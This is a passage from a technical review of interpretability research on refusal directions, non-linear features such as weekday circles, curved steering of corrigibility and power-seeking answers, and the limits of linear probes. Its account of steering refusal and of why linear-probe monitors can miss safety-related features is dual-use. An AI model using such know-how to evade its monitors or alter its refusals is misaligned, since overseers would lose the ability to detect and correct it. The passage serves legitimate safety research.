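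If this is right, "the refusal direction" refers to different features at different depths. A low cosine between layers 20 and 31 could then reflect a change of feature as well as a change in one feature's direction. However, each category had only 20 test prompts. At layer 31, the harmful-content component's effect on questions about the model had a confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 5, which barely excludes zero. The intervals for the self-reference component at layer 20 included zero.

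In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content difference-in-means direction at layer 20 while the model responded to ten questions about itself. The refusal rate barely changed, staying above 80 percent, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. Conversely, adding the self-reference vector on harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75, compared with 0.22 for a random vector.

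The first list of phrases included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may reflect more formulaic wording. The random controls still show that these directions affect the manner of refusal specifically. The first effect also appeared in Gemma 2 2B at layer 12.

### The case for one shared component

The single-direction view could still hold even if many vectors produce refusal and affect its wording, as long as they all act on one shared component that determines whether the model refuses.

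Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide the best support for this reply. They used three methods, difference in means and two kinds of training, to obtain refusal vectors at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they then identified a circuit, a set of connections between the model's components that carries the vector's effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections were enough to carry 85 percent of the effect on next-token scores.

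The three circuits were nearly the same. For any two of them, at least about 90 percent of the smaller circuit's connections also belonged to the larger one, compared with at most about 15 percent under random selection. The circuit for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas a random circuit twice as large carried less than a tenth. So vectors that look quite different can act through nearly the same circuit. The shared part may lie mostly near the output, since all three vectors have to make the model write similar refusals. The experiment also covered only one layer in each of two small models.

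The published cosines from Joad and colleagues' eleven categories also support the reply. If all eleven directions have length 1, these cosines imply that the best-fitting single direction accounts for 61 percent of their total squared length, and the next for 17 percent. Each category's direction has a cosine of at least 0.56 with the best-fitting one, including the two whose cosine with each other is −0.06. Nearly perpendicular directions can still share a component, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both do with (1, 1). Pan and colleagues similarly found one dominant direction and several smaller ones after safety fine-tuning.

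Some of this shared component comes from the method. Ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting the average of prompts from the same harmless pool, so they would overlap even if the refused prompts had nothing in common. The component that explains most of the geometry also may not be the one that causes refusal. The XSTest direction has the lowest cosine with the best-fitting direction, yet at a strength of 30 it made Gemma refuse 65 percent of harmless prompts, about as many as the direction for help with crimes.

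The reply also does not explain the differences in wording, or why the direction that separates refused from answered prompts is different for harmful and harmless prompts. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that the residual stream and the written reasoning carry refusal jointly, so a direction in the activations may be only part of the mechanism.

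One can test whether a single linear score decides refusal by steering along two directions at once, at strengths small enough to keep activations within their normal range. Measuring each direction's effect separately is not enough, because one can always construct a linear score that matches the separate effects of eleven linearly independent directions. If each of the two directions alone raises the log-odds of refusal by 1, they should together raise it by 2 if a single linear score decides refusal. A smaller combined effect would suggest that either mechanism can trigger refusal without the other, and a larger one would suggest that they reinforce each other. In both cases the decision to refuse would be non-linear, though the directions themselves could still be straight.

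## Features that are not straight lines

A refusal cone contains many directions, but each is straight, so more of the feature always means moving further in the same direction. A straight line cannot represent the cycle of the days of the week, because Monday follows Sunday and a line does not return to its start.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed that several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and that some of them use the circle to calculate. Safety-related features might be curved similarly, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Most of it shows that activations look curved, or that a method that allows for curvature works better in some models, and there are simpler explanations for both.

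### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two features side by side fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. Let p be the probability distribution of a feature's values over the inputs on which the feature is active. They call the feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

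- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, which means that b is zero for some share of the inputs. An example is a code with a separate coordinate for every breed of dog, since a text about poodles leaves the other coordinates at zero.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition, however it is rotated and shifted. A circle is irreducible because, for any rotation of the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, and because no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

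Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how far a feature is from meeting each condition. The first measure is the smallest amount of information that one part of the feature gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second.

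Weekdays fit this definition less well than a full circle does. A line can pass through any two of seven evenly spaced points, so the band can always hold at least 29 percent of them. A strict reading of the mixture condition would even make the seven points reducible. They fit better if the model also uses the positions between the days, as Mistral 7B appears to do. It places "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

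Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping similar dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and scoring each group on both measures. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

### Adding days on a circle

If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the position of day n on the circle is

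(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Going two days ahead means turning by two-sevenths of the circle, which moves the point (x, y) to

(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

For Saturday this gives (1, 0) up to rounding, which is Monday.

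No single steering vector can move every day forward by two. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Saturday gives about (−1.4, 0), which lies outside the circle, midway between the directions of Thursday and Friday and directly opposite Monday, the correct answer.

Reading the day is still linear. The dot product with Monday's position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The calculation is what makes a non-linear step necessary. For a fixed number of days the turn is a matrix, but if the number varies too, the network has to combine two angles:

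cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, which no linear map can do.

### Evidence that models use the circle

Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
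| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but answers few of the questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested the circle by changing activations directly. At the token that names the day, they fitted a plane in which the activations form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

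The plane therefore carries enough information for the later computation. The model may also use information outside the plane, but the experiment could not test this because the averaging removed any other copy of the day. Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of answers suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

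They also tested whether the same plane works at neighbouring layers of Mistral. They compared a plane fitted to labelled days at layer 8 with one from the sparse autoencoder at that layer. The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer, so a lower score means a more successful intervention.

| Plane from layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
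| Fitted to labelled days | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| From the sparse autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The fitted plane worked slightly better than the autoencoder's plane at the layer where it was fitted, but it failed two layers earlier, where the autoencoder's plane still worked. The poor transfer came from how the plane was fitted, but an experimenter who had only that plane might have concluded that the feature had moved.

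Whether the circle counts against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call the feature linear because it lies within a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. They leave open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be non-linear, and they don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

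### Helices and onions

The circles may belong to a larger family of curved features. Lee and colleagues also credit the weekday and month circles to a 2025 paper by Modell and colleagues. They list a helix as well, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A helix combines a circle with a straight axis. If one turn covers ten numbers, then 3 and 13 have the same position on the circle, which gives the last digit, but different positions along the axis, which gives the size.

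Csordás and colleagues found a different kind of code in a GRU, a type of recurrent network. It represents a token's position in a sequence by magnitude, in concentric layers like those of an onion. As a simplified example, a network could store two yes-or-no answers along one direction by adding 2 for a yes to the first question and 1 for a yes to the second.

| First answer | Second answer | Stored value |
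|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 2 |
| yes | yes | 3 |

A threshold of 1.5 is enough to recover the first answer, but no single threshold can recover the second, because its yes cases are 1 and 3 and its no cases are 0 and 2. To recover the second answer, a decoder has to find the first, subtract its contribution, and then read what remains.

Lee and colleagues list onion codes only for the GRU. These codes are less useful in transformers because attention can go back to each earlier token, whereas a recurrent network has to store the whole sequence so far in one state. In many transformers, normalization also makes it harder to store information in an activation's length alone, though the relative sizes of its components survive.

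### Curves for graded quantities

Weekdays and months repeat, so a circle suits them. Most safety-related features do not repeat, but they may come in degrees, as harmfulness does. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of Beliefs* that a graded quantity can also lie on a curve.

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve.

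Linear classifiers trained at each layer could still distinguish nine values of the mean, with accuracy rising from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means did worse on pairs further along the curve. To see why, suppose the activation follows an arc and is (cos t, sin t) at angle t. A probe that distinguishes 0 from 20 degrees will point almost straight up, so its reading is roughly sin t, which rises only until about 90 degrees and is back near its starting value at 180. In the same way, a harmfulness probe trained on mild cases could give extreme cases a low score if the feature curved far enough.

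Steering in a straight line also had the side effect of widening the predicted distribution. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predicted mean moved towards 500, but the standard deviation grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

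The curve alone does not explain this result. They describe the steered activations as coming from the last layer, where the derivation by Park, Choe and Veitch applies. Leaving normalization aside, an activation halfway between two others gives each number the average of their two log-probabilities, up to a constant. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700,

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 40,000

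Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the extra constant and leaves a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation as before. The model's final normalization would, if anything, make it narrower, because the midpoint between two activations of equal length is shorter and has to be scaled up. The wider spread therefore suggests that the model's predictions are not exactly normal, perhaps because they give unlikely numbers too much probability. Whether a straight path distorts the output depends on these details as well as the shape of the curve.

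Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical sequences and note that natural language rarely provides continuous quantities with known values.

### Curved steering for power-seeking and corrigibility

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved steering on safety-related behaviour, using multiple-choice questions about self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

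They first tried to measure how curved the activations are. They trained autoencoders that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it. For pairs of activations, they divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the two codes. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But the distance along the surface is in the units of the activations, while the straight-line distance is in the units of the codes. If the decoder multiplied every code by 3 and placed it on a flat plane, every ratio would be 3. A decoder that stretched one coordinate more than another would produce a range of ratios without any curvature. The straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations would be a better denominator.

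The steering experiment does not depend on this measure. Raval and colleagues used polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which represents each activation by products of its coordinates. A curve can become straight in this new space. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line segment when x² and y² are the coordinates. The method finds the difference in means in the new space, moves each activation along it, and maps the result approximately back to an ordinary activation. It then restores whatever part of the activation the mapping lost. The same step in the new space can therefore move two activations in different directions and by different amounts.

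The table shows the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |

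Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons. Results were mixed for the tone of open-ended answers. In Llama, straight steering did better for humour, rudeness and excitement, and curved steering did better for sadness.

If a feature is curved, steering along the curve should work better than steering in a straight line. Braun's anti-steerable inputs led to this prediction, and these results are consistent with it. But the straight method hardly worked at all in Phi, which may be due more to the setup than to the geometry. Raval and colleagues steered at one layer per model, chosen because the two kinds of activation were easy to tell apart there, but Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for detection may not be the best for steering.

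The curved method also has the advantage of adapting to each activation. Raval and colleagues grouped the activations for corrigibility in Llama and found that the groups had quite different straight steering directions. They offer this as a reason why curved steering works, although corrigibility in Llama is the one comparison where it did worse. The groups might also reflect different kinds of question, each with its own straight direction. Giving each group its own straight vector would test this. If that worked as well as the curved method, the steering results would be evidence that the direction depends on the input, not that the feature is curved.

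### What curved plots of refusal show

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods to reduce the activations of six chat models to a few dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the activations onto the directions in which they vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear and are designed to keep points that are close in the full space close together on the plot.

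Hildebrandt and colleagues scored the separation between harmful and harmless prompts on the reduced data. After rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, the score is

(average distance within groups − average distance between groups) / √D

where D is the number of dimensions. It is 0 for groups that overlap completely and close to −1 for tight, distant clusters. The table gives the best score for each method, with the layer in brackets.

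| Model | Layers | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | −0.45 (12) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | −0.51 (24) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 24 | −0.46 (1) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | −0.44 (4) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom 560M | 24 | −0.41 (5) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom 3B | 30 | −0.40 (6) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

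Under PCA, the groups separated best in the early layers of the Qwen models, a little later in the Bloom models, and in the second half of the network in the Llama models. The non-linear methods gave better scores for every model, and Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is non-linear and multi-dimensional.

A weak PCA score is compatible with perfect linear separation, so this conclusion does not follow. For example, the harmful prompts could all have a first coordinate of 1 and the harmless ones a first coordinate of 0, with both groups spread evenly over the same range of a second coordinate. A threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate would separate them without error, but the score would be only −0.44, because the spread along the second coordinate adds to the distances within each group. If another method plotted the same groups as two tight clumps in opposite corners, the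 score would be −1, though the groups would be no easier to tell apart. All the PCA scores in the table are close to −0.44.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a separability of 0.988 along the refusal direction at the middle layer of the Llama 3.2 1B chat model, and steering along that direction worked. The PCA score of −0.45 for the same model is therefore poor evidence against a straight direction.

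The experiment also compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones. The two sets come from different collections and probably differ in vocabulary. In Qwen2 0.5B, the best PCA separation came right after the first attention block, which seems too early for the model to be deciding whether to refuse. The clusters may reflect the subject of the prompts more than how the models respond to them.

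Evidence that the model uses the feature non-linearly would have to come from other experiments. These could test whether a non-linear probe predicts refusal on new prompts better than a linear one, or whether moving activations along the supposed curve changes refusal in ways that no straight movement can. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports intervention evidence for a non-linear feature that governs refusal, mainly in the middle layers.

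### Storing a feature and reading it out

The word "linear" often refers to two different properties, and the onion example had only the first for both answers. The network stored both answers linearly, because each yes added a fixed amount along a direction, but a linear probe could read only one of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, call storing features this way linear representation and being able to read them with a linear probe linear accessibility.

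In their model, an activation is a sum of feature vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's value zᵢ:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A linear probe bᵢ reads feature i as

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. The reading is accurate only if bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, though those vectors need not be perpendicular to one another.

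Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. With non-linear decoding, an older result shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear decoding, they proved that d must grow at least in proportion to

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

and that growth in proportion to k² log m is enough. If ten times as many features are active at once, a layer needs roughly ten times as many dimensions with non-linear decoding but up to about a hundred times as many with linear decoding. In both cases, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

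These bounds apply to decoders that work for every combination of k active features. A real model could need fewer dimensions if some combinations never occur or if occasional errors are acceptable. Even so, Garg and colleagues show that a layer can store features that no linear probe reads accurately. The next layer begins with a linear step, so features that it uses immediately should be easy to read linearly. Features that only later layers use could stay in a less accessible form. A monitor that relies on linear probes might then miss a safety-related feature at one layer and find it at another.

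Billa appears to have found such a delay in Gemma 2 2B. The study tested two ways of reading the answers to five families of simple questions from each layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation. The non-linear probe first passes the activation through a small non-linear network trained on questions of the same family. The table gives the layer at which each method first passed Billa's accuracy threshold, 50 percent for the non-linear probe and 10 percent for the logit lens.

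| Family | Non-linear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 1 | 19 |
| Geography | 7 | 22 |
| Arithmetic | 11 | 21 |
| Changing a word's form | 19 | 18 |
| Analogies | 20 | 17 |

In three families, the non-linear probe succeeded 10 to 18 layers earlier than the logit lens. Billa interprets this gap as a sign of non-linear encoding. But the logit lens uses a fixed linear map rather than the best possible one, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the activations was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. The information may therefore lie along a linear direction that the output matrix does not read out. Later layers would then have to rotate that direction, as they rotate many others.

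Billa also tested a learned linear correction to the logit lens, which made the answers readable two to five layers earlier but did not close the gap. However, this correction was trained on general text, while the non-linear probe was trained on the questions. A linear correction trained on the same questions would show how much of the gap depends on non-linearity.

Billa's steering results are more informative. They come from 24 other two-answer families, such as the continent of a place or whether a number is odd. In five models, the logit lens's best accuracy at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering on the answer. Every answer was a single token, so the result may not carry over to refusal or deception, which unfold over many tokens.

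### The Othello defence and its limits

A linear probe may fail because the experimenter chose the wrong feature. The accuracy of the Othello probes described earlier rose from between 62 and 75 percent to 99 percent when the labels changed from "black or white" to "mine or yours".

Both results can come from the same activations. Let s be 1 for the current player's stones and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a stone is then the product st, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

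| s (whose stone) | t (who moves) | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |
| −1 | −1 | black |

If we plot the cases with s and t as coordinates, the two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases at the other corners. No straight line separates black from white, although one does separate the player's own stones from the opponent's. The truth probes that failed on negated statements involved a similar product, that of a statement's truth and whether it contains "not".

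This defence of linearity is fair, and it could also apply to safety-related features. If a linear probe cannot predict refusal at some layer, the model may still represent simpler features linearly there, such as a harmful topic and a fictional setting, and combine them into a decision at a later layer.

However, the same defence makes the hypothesis untestable if any substitute feature is acceptable. For any weights w, a feature defined as present when w·h is above zero is linear by construction, even in an untrained network. For the weekday circle, a defender can say that the real features are the horizontal and vertical positions, each of which a linear probe can read. For the onion code, a defender can say that the real feature is the stored value from 0 to 3.

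Lee and colleagues describe two more reasons a claim can go unrefuted. First, two studies may use the same name for different features. One study of gender replaces "king" with "queen", while another looks at assumptions about nurses. Second, new models keep replacing the ones researchers have tested, and a result for one model need not hold for the next. Their definition therefore fixes the model, location, feature and dataset before the test.

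The Othello substitute is convincing because it has a meaning apart from the probe. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves can use one procedure for both if it represents stones relative to the player. High probe accuracy alone would not provide this support. Accuracy also has to be measured on new examples, because a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any labels. Testing more features makes a lucky pass more likely. If each of ten unsuitable features has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

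To apply these limits to refusal, researchers could list a few alternative features before testing any, such as the harmfulness of the topic, fictional framing and whether the request is beyond the model's abilities. The defence succeeds at a layer if linear probes can read these features on new prompts and a simple combination of the readings predicts refusal as well as a non-linear probe does. If the non-linear probe still predicts refusal clearly better, researchers should record a failure of linearity for that model, layer, feature and dataset instead of looking for another substitute.
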